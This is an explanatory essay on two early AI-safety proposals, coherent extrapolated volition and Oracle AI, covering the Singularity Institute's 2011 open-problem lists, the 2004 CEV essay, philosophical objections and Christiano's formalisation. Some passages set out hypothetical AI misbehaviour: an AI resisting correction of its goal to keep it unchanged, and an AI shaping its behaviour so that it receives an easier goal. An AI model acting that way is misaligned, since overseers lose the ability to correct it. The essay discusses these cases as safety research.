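# Coherent Extrapolated Volition and Oracle AI: Two Early Research Topics of the Singularity Institute

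## What the Singularity Institute was asking in 2011

Coherent extrapolated volition and Oracle AI are two proposals for making an AI safe when it is far more capable than any human. The first would make the AI's goal coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the set of wishes humanity would agree on if people knew more, thought faster and had grown further together. The second would build an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute in California, set out CEV in a 2004 essay, and three researchers at Oxford wrote the main early paper on Oracle AI. In December 2011 the Institute's new director included both ideas in public lists of unsolved problems, where he asked whether researchers should give up on CEV and aim for Oracle AI instead.

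### The Institute, the forum and Oxford

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. "Singularity" was a popular word for the moment when machines overtake human intelligence. From 2006 to 2012 the Institute held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, which was one of its main activities in that period, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It then sold the conference to Singularity University and agreed to change its own name so that people would stop confusing the two organizations. In January 2013 it announced its new name, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013). Its website now uses the new name throughout, even on reports from 2011.

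Luke Muehlhauser joined as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. Supporters kept telling him they had no idea what the staff did, so he began publishing monthly reports. The first, MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), describes a small charity that was raising money, booking speakers, planning a separate organisation to teach rationality, and writing papers. Its unpublished research that month included work on population ethics, nuclear extinction risks and Oracle AI. The strategic plan of August 2011 had put public-facing research first, and MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) later claimed more peer-reviewed publications for 2012 than for all earlier years combined, including some that had slipped into 2013.

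LessWrong was a public forum about how to reason well, and the Institute's staff posted drafts there for criticism. AI was only one of its subjects. GreaterWrong (2011), an alternative site for reading the forum, lists the posts from 18 to 25 December. The most popular, with 143 points, was a report on a winter solstice celebration in New York, and a post in favour of spending money on ergonomics drew 212 comments. The list also includes meetup notices, reruns of Yudkowsky's older essays, some decision theory and an interview with the computer scientist Michael Littman about risks from AI. One member asked for feedback on a text called "Troubles With CEV", and readers voted the request down to minus 13.

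The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford gave the same questions an academic home. James Martin gave the university more than £70 million in 2005, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI with a small part of it, as *The misfit prodigy*, a portrait of Bostrom, relates. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* adds that the money covered a few people for three years, and that Anders Sandberg was one of the earliest hires. (FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after the university's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its hiring and fundraising, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's own website.)

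The Singularity Institute and FHI collaborated on research but shared no formal structure. In December 2011 Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute was writing a paper on AI arms races with FHI's Stuart Armstrong, and another with Bostrom on how hard AI is to build. Muehlhauser drew on Bostrom's notes for his first list of open problems, and in his second list he told potential donors that either institute was a good choice. The main study of Oracle AI, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), came from FHI, and Muehlhauser was already citing it in 2011.

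### Why a badly chosen goal looked fatal

Both institutes worried about superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than humans at reaching its goals across nearly all domains. They expected it to follow soon after the first AI of human ability. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, by Salamon and Muehlhauser, called this an intelligence explosion, in which people build a machine as capable as themselves and this leads fairly rapidly to much more capable ones. Muehlhauser (2011), in *So You Want to Save the World*, reproduced a short argument for it by Daniel Dewey, a research associate of the Institute. Dewey argued that hardware and software keep improving and nobody seems about to stop this, that human biology and human biases suggest our intelligence is far below the possible maximum, and that most AIs would have economic reasons to become more intelligent. He concluded that an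 explosion is very likely.

Readers outside the forum were less sure. On 28 December 2011, inetsee (2011) linked to *So You Want to Save the World* on Hacker News, a site for programmers. One commenter replied that only the claim about hardware and software was a fact, and that the rest was open to debate because nobody knows how to make a mind more intelligent. Another answered that "more intelligent" just means better at reaching goals with limited resources, so any AI with goals has a reason to improve itself. That is a fair answer about motive, but it doesn't show that the improvement would be easy or fast, which was the other half of the complaint.

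The next step in the argument concerns what such a machine would do, and here the Institute borrowed from economics. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, which an agent tries to make as high as it can. An agent, in turn, is a system that chooses actions because of the results it expects from them. It is usually uncertain about those results, so it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the products:

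EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, the sum runs over all outcomes *o*, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Muehlhauser cited Steve Omohundro, who called an AI "rationally shaped" if it came as close to this pattern as its limits allowed. Such a machine was appealing for safety work because people could predict its behavior, at least in outline. Muehlhauser thought that without a utility function, it would be hard to tell in advance what an AI would do, or whether that would be good for anyone.

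The paperclip maximiser is the standard example of how this goes wrong. Suppose U is the number of paperclips in existence. Running one factory makes a million clips for certain, which scores 10^6. Seizing the world's steel has a one in a thousand chance of making 10^15 clips and otherwise makes none, which scores 10^12, so the machine seizes the steel. If people die in the process, their deaths affect the score only if they change the number of clips. A commenter in the thread under inetsee's link described an extreme case in which an AI built to optimise a paperclip supply chain uses up humanity, the Earth and finally the Sun. Another quoted Yudkowsky's line that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

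The example would work equally well with other goals. Omohundro had argued that rational systems with very different goals would all find it useful to protect themselves, acquire resources, copy themselves and keep their goals unchanged. The Institute therefore did not expect to be able to correct a mistake in the goal after noticing it. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible will predict that changing this goal would lead to fewer paperclips, and it will act to prevent the change.

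One Hacker News reader could not see why anyone would build such a thing. People make AIs to serve them, he wrote, and an AI that serves people without constant instruction has to understand them. But an AI's understanding of people depends on the probabilities in the formula, while whether it cares about them depends on the utilities, so it could predict human wishes perfectly and give their fulfilment no weight. A commenter described a more ordinary version of the worry, in which an AI told to eliminate malaria burns off the biosphere, killing both mosquitoes and humans. Someone could add "without killing anyone" to the order, but any short list of such conditions will leave something out, and a superintelligence would search for the gaps more thoroughly than the people who wrote the list.

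Friendly AI was the Institute's name for a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity. The second half of Dewey's summary explains why the staff thought one was possible, partly through a story known as Gandhi's pill. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. In the same way, an AI with a good goal would keep that goal while it improved itself. The argument applies equally to the paperclip maximiser. Dewey also took a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern to suggest that there is some formally stated goal that humans most prefer. This argument is weaker, because the theorem gives a utility function to anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms of consistency, and Muehlhauser noted further down the same page that human choices violate them.

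### Muehlhauser's two lists

Muehlhauser, posting on LessWrong as lukeprog, published *Open Problems Related to the Singularity (draft 1)* on 13 December 2011 (lukeprog, 2011). It responded to a request the Institute often heard from researchers who already accepted its view of the future and wanted to know what to work on. The revised version, *So You Want to Save the World*, gives a paragraph of explanation and references for most of the questions. It also dates from December 2011. The Institute's report for that month lists it among the articles Muehlhauser wrote, and the Hacker News link shows that it was online by the 28th.

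Each version contains 29 entries, and Muehlhauser sorted them under the same headings both times: safe AI architectures, safe AI goals, and strategy.

Muehlhauser listed Oracle AI under architectures, together with other ways of confining or "boxing" a machine. He repeated the philosopher David Chalmers's point that a perfectly sealed AI would be useless, because people must at least be able to observe it and whatever they observe affects them. The problem is therefore to find a restriction that makes the machine harmless but leaves it useful. He thought that Armstrong and his co-authors had made a detailed proposal of this kind, but he had doubts about how safe it was and how long it would last. Somebody would also have to confine every other superhuman AI that anyone built. Yudkowsky had been less enthusiastic about the idea. He complained in *Dreams of Friendliness* that people regularly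 reinvent it, usually adding that an AI which only answers questions would not need to be Friendly.

Most of the other architecture questions concern machines that could hold a good goal if somebody supplied one, and they show how much the Institute thought was missing even then. One is the "5-and-10 problem", which Muehlhauser listed as a bug in Yudkowsky's decision theory. A reader then had to explain it to him properly. An agent that wants money must choose between $5 and $10. It reasons: "Suppose I take the $5. I always take the larger sum, so the $5 must be the larger sum. So I should take it." Each step looks harmless, but the agent reaches an absurd conclusion because it reasons from a supposition about its own choice while still making that choice. Another entry, from Peter de Blanc, concerns an AI that replaces its picture of the world with a better one. If its goal mentions people,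 and the new picture contains only particles and fields, the goal may no longer refer to anything.

CEV belongs under safe goals. One question there was how to derive a utility function from humans, who do not seem to have a coherent one. Economists and computer scientists had methods for inferring preferences from choices, but only for narrow sets of preferences, such as those relevant to one decision-support program. Another question was how to extrapolate from what people value now to what they would value after more thought. Philosophers had worked on this for a long time, but in Muehlhauser's judgement they had mainly shown that certain approaches fail. He also asked why the extrapolation should cover only humans, whether everyone's values would converge, and whether it might be better to program the AI to do what is morally right, without reference to human wishes.

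The strategy heading covers miscellaneous questions about forecasting, fundraising, arms races and dealings with governments. The staff took up some of these at once, and MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012) mentions a long series of discussions about which desirable futures were most probable and which of them people could most influence. Under the same heading, Muehlhauser wondered whether an oracle AI would be enough to protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, as a Friendly AI presumably would be.

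In the preliminaries to both versions he asked whether Friendly AI and CEV were coherent ideas at all, "given the confused nature of human 'values'", and whether to aim for something like Oracle AI instead. The draft described the alternative to Friendly AI as a "maxipok" solution, Bostrom's term for a policy that maximises the chance of an acceptable outcome rather than the best one, and gave Oracle AI as an example. The revision dropped the term and listed the options as Friendly AI, Oracle AI, or both. So in 2011 the Institute's director saw the oracle as a possible fallback in case nobody could make sense of the better goal. At least one Hacker News commenter understood the options in the same way: either machines come to share our values, or we stick to oracles that are indifferent to the physical world.

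Readers of the draft found two weaknesses that have little to do with the choice between CEV and oracles. One member, XiXiDu, pointed out that progress on many of these problems would also help people build unfriendly AI, since a better method of reasoning is useful for any goal. lukeprog conceded this for several of the architecture questions, and in the revision he argued that the work was necessary anyway, because without it only unfriendly AI would be possible. Another member asked why the draft didn't include political problems. XiXiDu replied that the public might react violently if it learned that a small private group intended to settle the future of the universe without asking anyone, though the other member thought people were more likely to laugh.

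The lists surveyed topics more than they set out a research programme. In *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*, Muehlhauser (2012) wrote that the Institute had still not explained most of its technical agenda, and that much of it should stay secret, like the DNA sequence of an artificial supervirus. He proposed a proper technical document on the part that was safe to publish, which would require 150 hours of his own time, two months of Yudkowsky's and $40,000 for other researchers. His sample of problems for the document includes formal definitions of value extrapolation, the step on which CEV depends, but has no entry for oracles.

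## Yudkowsky's 2004 essay: working out what one person would want

Extrapolation, the step that Muehlhauser still wanted somebody to formalise in 2012, means predicting what a person would choose if he were better placed to do so. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explained it in words, mostly through an imaginary man called Fred. CEV addressed only one of the problems he saw in Friendly AI, which was finding something nice for the AI to do. He also saw a need to keep a goal unchanged while the AI rewrites itself, and to design a framework for goals that doesn't wipe out humanity by accident, which he considered the hardest part. He offered no method for building any of this, and he noted on the first page that his ideas had changed within two days.

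### Fred's two boxes

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two closed boxes, A and B. He guesses that it is in A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in B. Fred has decided on box A, yet Yudkowsky held that in another sense Fred wants box B, and called this Fred's volition. A person's volition is what they would choose given relevant knowledge and reflection, as opposed to what they now decide.

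A friend who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, open both boxes, or hand him box B. He could also slip the diamond into box A, destroy box A with a flamethrower, or let Fred find out the hard way so that he chooses more carefully next time. These options interfere with Fred to very different degrees, and his volition does not determine which one the friend should pick. The example shows only that giving Fred box A because he asked for it does not really help him.

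Yudkowsky described the problem with giving Fred box A in four ways. Fred will be disappointed. He will predictably look back and wish he had taken box B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and named A only because he guessed the diamond was there. And he would have chosen B if he had known which box held the diamond. All four descriptions agree in this case, but they don't always. A drug that made Fred delighted with an empty box would prevent the disappointment and the regret, but he still wouldn't have a diamond. The rest of the essay relies mainly on the fourth description, and to a lesser extent on predicted regret.

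The case of the two boxes looks easy because the Fred who knows about box B is almost the same man as the Fred of today. Yudkowsky then asks Fred what the code of a Friendly AI should look like, which is harder because Fred is a hunter-gatherer from a place where nobody has heard of AI. He would need years of education, some of it in moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Small accidents along the way would lead different versions of him to write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of these versions as himself. Yet he already has wishes that bear on the matter. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that fills the solar system with them.

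A reader asked how anyone could calculate such a thing. Yudkowsky answered that he was thinking of a detailed model of the person's mind. The AI would use the model to estimate what would happen if someone upgraded that mind by giving it new knowledge or letting it think for a year, and what opinions it would hold after fifty more years of growing up. He wanted to phrase the question so that it had a factual answer, which an AI could estimate from evidence. He called the step from brain to volition "something complicated", and he admitted that naming a procedure doesn't make it work, since one could also name a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from the waving leaves.

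### Three changes to Fred

The boxes illustrate the condition "knew more". Yudkowsky gave a more mechanical account of it years later, in the comments under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* by Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (2012). Suppose a man mistakes a glass of bleach for water. A good model of him will predict that he drinks it. If the AI can separate what he ultimately values from what he believes, it can replace his beliefs with its own and run the model again. The model will then predict that he leaves the bleach alone.

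The AI keeps Fred's utility function, U, but replaces his probabilities, P, with its own. Suppose a diamond is worth 1 to Fred and an empty box 0, and he is 80 per cent sure the diamond is in box A. By his own beliefs, box A has an expected utility of 0.8 and box B 0.2. The AI knows the diamond is in box B, so by its probabilities box A has an expected utility of 0 and box B 1. The calculation is easy once U and P are separated. But Yudkowsky conceded that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, and nothing guarantees that it would contain a distinct set of values that an engineer could extract.

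If a person "thought faster", they might choose a different plan. Fred wants a banana and has designed an elaborate system of ropes and sticks to get it. After another week of thought, he would see and prefer a simple way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also used the phrase to mean thinking better, for instance with more neurons. Fred's goal stays the same, but a year of thought about religion or politics could change a person's goals, and not always because the arguments were good. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a later account of the same idea, therefore lets the person consider more arguments only "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain". Somebody still has to decide which persuasive arguments count as hacking, because more computing power doesn't settle that question.

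The condition "were more the people we wished we were" goes furthest, because it changes what Fred wants. Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. A look inside his mind shows that he simply hates Steve and invented this reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates no one. No such beings exist, but suppose his wish to be free of hatred would survive learning this and grow stronger over the years. The AI then works out what Fred would want if he had less hatred, and finds that he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concluded that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

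An article on LessWrong gives a milder example, in which a person thinks he wants to outlaw green shoes out of the goodness of his heart. Then he sees a printout of his emotions and finds a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them.

These results depend on what kind of man Fred now wishes to be, as well as on prediction. An AI could also predict what Fred would want if he had more hatred in him, and this more hateful Fred would be glad to see Steve dead. Yudkowsky distinguished "human", what people are, from "humane", what they wish they were, and he meant the extrapolation to follow the second. If Fred wished he were more ruthless, the same procedure would strengthen the case for murder. Yudkowsky said he would not help that Fred either, but he based this on his own ethics. The example covers only what would count as helping Fred. Steve's wish to stay alive enters when the AI combines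 the wishes of many people.

### Spread, muddle and distance

The further the AI moves from the real Fred, the less anyone should trust the result. Yudkowsky proposed three measures of this, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace.

Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. If the AI can predict only a 30 per cent chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, there is spread in his volition about bananas. Extrapolation can increase spread, since one open question about what sort of person to become may affect thousands of later choices. It can also reduce spread. Someone who cannot choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person.

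Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred is muddled if he would not want a banana once he got one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't get one. He is also muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but is bewildered and angry when box A turns out to be empty. Better prediction does not help, because no outcome would satisfy him.

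Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person now. At a short distance, the person would readily agree after hearing the explanation, as Fred would about box B. At a medium distance, the person would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious. Yudkowsky put the verdict on Steve at a medium distance, but thought the distance would be short if people routinely edited their own minds. At a long distance, the person would find the conclusion incomprehensible rather than outrageous.

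Yudkowsky did not want people to treat each other this way. A friend should not extrapolate beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, and if Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky's reasons were that people predict one another badly and that evolution has given them a strong tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". Nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's true will while Fred protests. Yudkowsky acknowledged that society makes exceptions, such as parents with children, but called them dangerous.

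Yudkowsky argued that an AI should be allowed to do what a friend may not, because a machine that grants wishes needs different precautions. He saw little moral difference between shooting Fred and a genie granting Fred a wish that will kill him, even if the genie first explains the danger and Fred orders it to stop the backtalk. The ban on friends also rests on two human weaknesses, poor prediction and the urge to meddle, which an AI might not have. This is a fair point about a finished AI that works as intended, but the human programmers who choose the extrapolation procedure have both weaknesses.

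### Why not give the AI a list of principles?

All this is a lot of trouble compared with writing down what is good. Yudkowsky complained that nearly everyone who thought about AI morality arrived with four great moral principles or ten commandments, and he used a little mathematics to show what such a list omits. Imagine that everything a person cares about adds up to one utility function with many parts:

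U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

The number 245 stands for the hundreds of separate drives in human psychology. The programmers write ten rules, which give the AI the function V(x) = V₁(x) + … + V₁₀(x). Some harm will come from mismatches between V₁ and U₁, but the larger problem is that the AI gives no weight to U₁₁ through U₂₄₅. If V₁ is protection from injury and U₁₁ is liberty, then locking everyone in a padded room might raise V₁ by 5 and lower U₁₁ by 100. The AI would count only the gain of 5, so it would lock everyone in. Yudkowsky compared this to the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from all pain and distress but care nothing for their freedom.

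Yudkowsky expected lists of moral principles to do worse in practice than extrapolation. People who write such lists usually try to give the AI ten moral sentences without the emotions that give those sentences their ordinary meaning. A human student already has those emotions and can fill in the rest, but an AI would have only the literal sentences. List writers also don't plan for being wrong. Yudkowsky recalled that black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus within living memory, and asked which normal practice of today will horrify later generations. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. A list written today would make today's mistakes permanent, whereas extrapolation might find what people would later regret and avoid it now. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) likewise argued that human values are too complex to specify directly, and turned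 to theories of ideal preference instead. Bostrom calls the general strategy "indirect normativity", which means giving the AI a way to find the right goal instead of the goal itself.

The argument works well against short lists, but it doesn't show that extrapolation is safe. "Knew more" and "thought faster" are also a short list written by programmers, and an error there could spoil everything that follows. Yudkowsky's defence was that the person has a say in how the AI extrapolates him. Before the AI includes one of Fred's desires in his volition, it should check whether Fred would want that desire included.

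This raises a worry about circularity, which Yudkowsky addressed in replying to a reader, Samantha Atkins, who had asked about the vision of rare, wise individuals. He wrote that one cannot define "flongy" as whatever one would call flongy if one were flongier. One can ask what Fred would call wise if he knew more and thought faster, then make the model of Fred wiser by that standard and repeat the question, keeping track of the model's growing distance from the real Fred. The first step must therefore use terms that do not presuppose wisdom. Yudkowsky hoped that the repetition would settle into a steady state, but he gave no proof that it would, or that a slightly different start would lead to the same result.

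### Sobel's objections

Philosophers had worked on a similar idea for more than a century. Henry Sidgwick suggested in 1874 that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, illustrates the appeal of such a view with the case of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible.

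Muehlhauser and Williamson explain that the simple version soon ran into difficulties. A woman who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows the time and has no wish to look it up. Peter Railton therefore asked what the informed self would want the uninformed self to want, in her actual situation. Rosati (1995) called theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" theories because a better version of each person advises the real one.

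Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. Muehlhauser and Williamson found four objections in his paper and asked whether they also count against "Personal CEV", their name for the part of the proposal that concerns one individual.

One problem is that Fred has more than one possible advisor. His outlook changes over time, so the informed Fred of this year may give different advice from the informed Fred of next year. Picking one of them seems arbitrary, and averaging their advice requires a rule for how much weight to give each. Somebody could claim that they would all agree, but that claim needs its own argument.

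Two more objections rest on Sobel's assumptions that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one life can prevent a person from experiencing another as he would have before. To choose properly between the islets and a city, Fred must know what fishing on the islets is like for a man who has never seen a city, and he can't find that out once he has lived in one. The best remedy Sobel could construct was amnesia. The ideal Fred lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. The first objection is that remembering the fisherman's contentment among memories of a thousand other lives may be nothing like having it, so the ideal Fred may still misjudge. The second is that the process might drive him mad. Defining the ideal Fred as sane may not solve this, because a Fred who could come through the process sane might no longer resemble the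 original.

The last objection is that the ideal Fred, used to a far better existence, might see the real Fred's life the way people see a future with severe brain damage, and advise him to die. Sobel objected less to the advice than to the bias behind it, since such an advisor judges the real Fred's life by comparing it with his own.

The common idea is Sobel's claim, quoted in Murphy (1999), that the limits such theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". If that is right, giving Fred more information produces someone who values things differently, rather than revealing what Fred cared about all along.

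### Replies to Sobel

Muehlhauser and Williamson first pointed out that the two projects have different purposes. An Ideal Advisor theory is an account of what it is for something to be good for Fred, so one clear counterexample refutes it. Personal CEV is a method for an AI to find out what is good for Fred, which can be useful even if it is only roughly right.

They then described one such method, a "parliamentary model" adapted from Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of Fred, starting from different times and developing along different paths. It appoints some of them to a parliament, where they vote and make trades. This combines the voices, and nobody needs amnesia because no member has to live more than one life. They were less sure about the advice to die. They also conceded that no member could compare his life with all the others, and that if most paths lead to insanity, a random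 selection would produce "a vote by the mad".

A commenter asked why a parliament should settle disputes within one person when nobody accepts it as the final answer to disputes between people. This is a serious difficulty because the parliament needs voting rules, and different rules would give Fred a different volition. The parliament also needs a way to decide how many seats each voice gets, which leaves open the question of how to weigh the voices.

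LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes a remark by Yudkowsky that seems to address the crowd of Freds more directly. He wrote that even when extrapolating a single human, the AI should act only on the parts that are coherent, and that where several endpoints are possible, it should keep acceptable paths to them open and not choose by itself. Disagreement between the Freds would then count as "spread" and be a reason for caution. The commenter torekp made a compatible point in the discussion of Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's paper that Muehlhauser had requested. A good definition of "bald" leaves some heads undecided, and similarly, if some informed versions of a man recommend one life and some another, perhaps neither life is better for him.

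Gwern raised a different objection to Sobel's argument. He read it as requiring an advisor who never errs in judging lives, a premise he thought would ruin every moral theory. He used Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can correctly answer a nontrivial question about the behaviour of all possible programs. If a life can contain arbitrary computations, then no advisor that is itself a program can rate every possible life correctly. But a believer in strict duties has the same problem when a computer claims to be conscious and forbids him to switch it off. Without the premise, the advisor can make mistakes, and most of Sobel's difficulties become ordinary limits on accuracy.

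One reader found the whole dispute strange, because anybody can judge that Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, has a better day than Bob, who spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. Another reader replied that recognising one program that obviously halts does not solve the halting problem. Both are right, but the difference matters for CEV because an AI searching for the best possible outcome will look far beyond the lives people have led so far, where the comparisons are less obvious.

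Murphy suggested that requiring less information might avoid the criticism. The 2004 essay does require less, because "knew more" is a much weaker condition than "knew everything". But in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, people know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does and know themselves perfectly, so Sobel's objections apply again with nearly full force.

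Yudkowsky replied to Sobel's argument in the comments under Muehlhauser and Williamson's article. He traced the advice to die to a quirk of human judgement: people rate outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand, and a loss feels about two to two and a half times as large as an equal gain. If death counts as 0, Fred's life as 30 and the ideal life as 100, Fred is better off alive. But an advisor who stands at 100 sees Fred's life as a loss of 70, which feels like 140 or more. Psychologists can use this quirk to lead people into circular preferences, so an AI would have to remove it anyway to get a consistent utility function. Removing it would eliminate one source of the advisor's bias, though there could be others.

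Yudkowsky rejected Sobel's assumption that the person who lives a life is the best judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he did not want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. He wanted his present values to judge the experiences of his future selves, caring about those selves without adopting their cravings. He admitted that the difficulty then becomes how to design such a judge. This approach is also in tension with the essay's hope of finding moral growth that people cannot yet see, because the judge has to accept some changes of mind and dismiss others.

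David Enoch has raised a different puzzle, which a commenter under Gwern's post quotes at length. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a dead battery would be no defect. Similarly, if Fred's wishes *make* things good for him, it is unclear why anyone should improve the wishes first. Muehlhauser and Williamson can reply that Fred's improved wishes are only evidence of something else, as a watch is evidence of the time. They would then need to explain what that something is, and their article doesn't. In 2004 Yudkowsky said only that he would take the answer his better self would give and "call it the right answer".

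### Christiano's formalisation

Even if philosophers never settle this, an AI would still need an exact goal. Yudkowsky used chess to explain what exactness requires. Telling a program to make "good moves" is useless, even if one adds that good moves are wise and well informed. But a rule for recognising a won position, combined with a search through all possible continuations, defines perfect play. No computer can finish that search, but programmers can then work on approximations.

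In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Paul Christiano tried to give a person's considered wishes a definition of this kind. He wrote most of the paper while visiting FHI.

1. Choose a person and write down a mathematical model of that person's brain, H. Given what the brain perceives, H determines what it does next.
2. Specify a hypothetical environment, E, also in mathematical terms. In it the modelled person has powerful resources, including computers, and as much time as he needs.
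3. Let H deliberate in E until it produces an output.
4. Define the AI's utility function by that output: U = output(H, E).

Christiano later used a one-line version in *Indirect decision theory*, defining U(w) as how good he would judge a world w to be after idealised reflection.

The formula determines the result of the deliberation even if nobody runs the deliberation, just as arithmetic determines the trillionth digit of π even if nobody calculates it. An AI can therefore start with weak hardware and reason about what the person would probably conclude. Much of this is easy to guess, for instance that the person would not ask for the extinction of humanity. As the AI improves, its guesses improve, but its goal stays the same. The definition doesn't use terms such as "wise" and "good". If the person needs a theory of wisdom, he can develop one during the deliberation.

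Christiano claimed that this was the first precise goal he knew of that was "not terrible", meaning that it doesn't obviously lead to terrible consequences when an AI pursues it without restrictions. The paperclip maximiser and a list of ten rules both fail this low standard. He didn't think that it solved the problem of controlling an AI.

The formula is exact, but it gives a good result only if several assumptions hold. H must resemble the real person closely enough, and that person must be clever and decent enough to use the time well. He must also stay sane. Yudkowsky had warned against extrapolating the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell", and Christiano's environment starts out much like that, though with an excellent computer. The person may be able to create company there, but he has to get that right too. The formula also handles Sobel's problem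 of many possible versions of one person by stipulating that the version who finally presses the button counts. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects to a prior assumption, that ethics consists of scoring outcomes, and suggests that people may choose this view because it is the easiest one to teach a computer.

If guessing is not good enough, the AI might also turn the planet into computers to calculate the answer, before it has learned that the answer forbids this. If the person inside studies the AI before deciding on its goal, the AI's behaviour affects which goal it receives, so it has a reason to behave in a way that leads to an easy goal. The person can guard against this by finishing the goal without looking at the AI. *An argument against indirect normativity*, a post on LessWrong, claimed another weakness but kept the details secret. Someone who had worked out the details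 agreed that it was a weakness.

### Would the simulated Fred be a person?

To predict what Fred would think after fifty years, an AI might model him in such detail that the model has experiences of its own. The AI would then have created a person, perhaps made him suffer, and switched him off once it had its answer. People asked about this so often that Yudkowsky marked the question "Frequently Asked".

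He first answered that people imagine each other all the time, at least roughly, without bringing anyone into existence. He also argued that perfect simulation is impossible, because random quantum events would soon make the copy diverge from the original. He therefore spoke only of *predictable* extrapolation, in which the AI looks for general features of Fred's later opinions that it can forecast with confidence and records the rest as spread. A ban on conscious simulations might limit how well the AI can predict one individual, but it could still predict a whole population, much as a pollster can forecast an election without knowing how any one voter will decide. Yudkowsky imagined the AI being 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on something. He thought this might be enough for "emergency first aid" to humanity, but if it was not, CEV would fail.

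This answer is weakest for a single person, the case this part of the essay is about, because it gives up accuracy about Fred and relies on the crowd. The parliamentary model has a worse problem, because it needs many fairly accurate versions of the same person, and Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledged that the AI might acquire duties towards them. A commenter under their article quoted an Iain Banks novel in which advanced civilisations face this dilemma. Most of them either avoid simulating people in that much detail or keep the simulation running forever, because ending it would be genocide. Christiano's AI can avoid the problem as long as rough reasoning about H is enough, but every gain in accuracy brings it closer to simulating H.

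Yudkowsky also worried that the ban could distort the result by preventing the AI from working out what people would decide about certain moral questions, including which simulations are conscious. He told readers to ask him again in a year. Eight years later he wrote that he still had no good idea how to build a judge that cares about conscious experiences without having any itself, and compared the task to modelling things getting wet without modelling any water.

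## Yudkowsky's 2004 essay: from one person to all of humanity

Even if an AI can forecast a crowd better than it can forecast Fred, it still has to turn several billion forecasts into one decision. Yudkowsky (2004) announced the essay that June in *Update to Friendly AI theory*, under its first title, "Collective Volition". He wrote, presumably as a joke, that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the entire human species was okay with the plan. Readers did object, and the essay ends with a list of their questions and his answers.

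### Growing up together

The condition "had grown up farther together" means that the AI should extrapolate people as they interact, rather than each in isolation. Yudkowsky included it because real people spend their lives influencing one another, so a model without other people in it would be inaccurate. He also thought that some of what makes people nicer comes from living with others. For example, if Fred's hatred of Steve would fade after ten years of living next door to Steve's children, an AI that modelled Fred alone would not predict the change.

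Other people can also make a person worse, so the AI may leave some influences out. For example, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI need not find the most appealing trash-talk TV show and predict what everyone would believe after watching it. Somebody must still decide which influences count, and his only test was to ask what people would want their own extrapolation to include. He admitted that social life is probably too complicated to predict in detail, though he thought the same of a single person.

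The AI should act on the extrapolated wishes only where they converge and cohere. Convergence concerns decisions humanity has not made yet. If the future depends on such a decision, the AI should keep the options open and wait for people to make it. Coherence concerns people who want different things, for which the essay has more detailed rules.

### Why coherence is not a majority vote

Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement, without strong opposition, between many extrapolated wishes that are predictable and don't contradict themselves. Coherence increases as more people agree, and as they hold the wish with stronger feeling or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts less. A minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might therefore be outweighed by a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent.

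He gave no formula for this, but an invented one shows how it could happen. Give each side a score equal to its percentage of the population, times the strength of its wish, times the clarity of its wish, where strength and clarity run from 0 to 1:

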